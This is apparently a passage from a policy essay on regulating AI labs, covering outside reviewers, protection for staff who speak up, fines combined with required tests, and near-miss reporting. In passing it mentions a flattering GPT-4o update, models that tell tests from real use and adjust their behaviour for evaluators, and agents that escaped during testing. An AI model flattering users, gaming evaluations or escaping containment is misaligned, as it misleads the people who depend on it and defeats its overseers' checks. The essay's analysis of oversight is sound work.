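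In a lab governed by routine, the review would soon become an item on the release calendar. This is useful if the launch cannot proceed without the reviewer's signature. But a reviewer who used standard tests in April 2025 would probably have approved the flattering GPT-4o update, because those tests did not measure flattery. Reviewers need time for unscripted testing and permission to act on a well-founded suspicion.

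If factions within a lab shape its decisions, an outside reviewer becomes an ally for worried staff. Google's testers objected to Bard and OpenAI's Model Behavior team had doubts about GPT-4o, but neither group could stop the launch. An outside reviewer who had heard their concerns could have passed them on to the regulator. Staff must be free to speak to reviewers without a manager's permission, which SB 53 does not guarantee. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, some employees may say as little as possible.

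Under the imitation model, labs would probably hire the same few respected reviewers and run the same tests, so one blind spot could affect the whole industry. A lab that used one of these reviewers would also have a good excuse if something went wrong. The regulator could reduce the danger of a shared blind spot by using several reviewing teams with different methods and publishing what each one missed.

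The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warns that models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure loses much of its value when a system can adjust its behaviour for evaluators. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before sale and can recall them later. An AI regulator would need similar powers, though it could not recall an open-weight model.

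The rule would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally. Even those tests might not cover models still in training, which need secure test environments and close monitoring.

### Measures that work under several explanations

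Fines and required tests are more useful together. Suppose that, without a new law, a lab's release routine has a 30 percent chance of detecting a serious danger, and managers who know about the danger have a 50 percent chance of acting on it. The danger then stops the launch 15 percent of the time. If a large fine raises the managers' chance of acting to 90 percent, the launch is stopped 27 percent of the time. If a better test instead raises the chance of detection to 80 percent, the launch is stopped 40 percent of the time, and with both measures, 72 percent. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the fine does not improve the tests, but it shows why a regulator unsure whether strategy or momentum explains a lab's decisions should use both.

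Outside review with assigned reviewers is a good choice under all four explanations if a bad result can stop a launch. Legal protection for staff who talk to those reviewers is inexpensive and also helps a strategic regulator, because it increases the chance of finding violations. Requiring reports of near misses is also worthwhile, because managers and other labs can learn from them and routines can be updated. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline does little to produce such reports, because the definition of a critical incident excludes most near misses.

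Limits on the pace of development are harder to recommend with confidence. They are most valuable if labs are moving faster than they themselves think wise, but a great deal could be lost if the dangers are smaller than feared. Much of their value also depends on whether officials can measure progress inside a lab. Evaluators could start collecting evidence of that progress well before Congress agreed on a limit.
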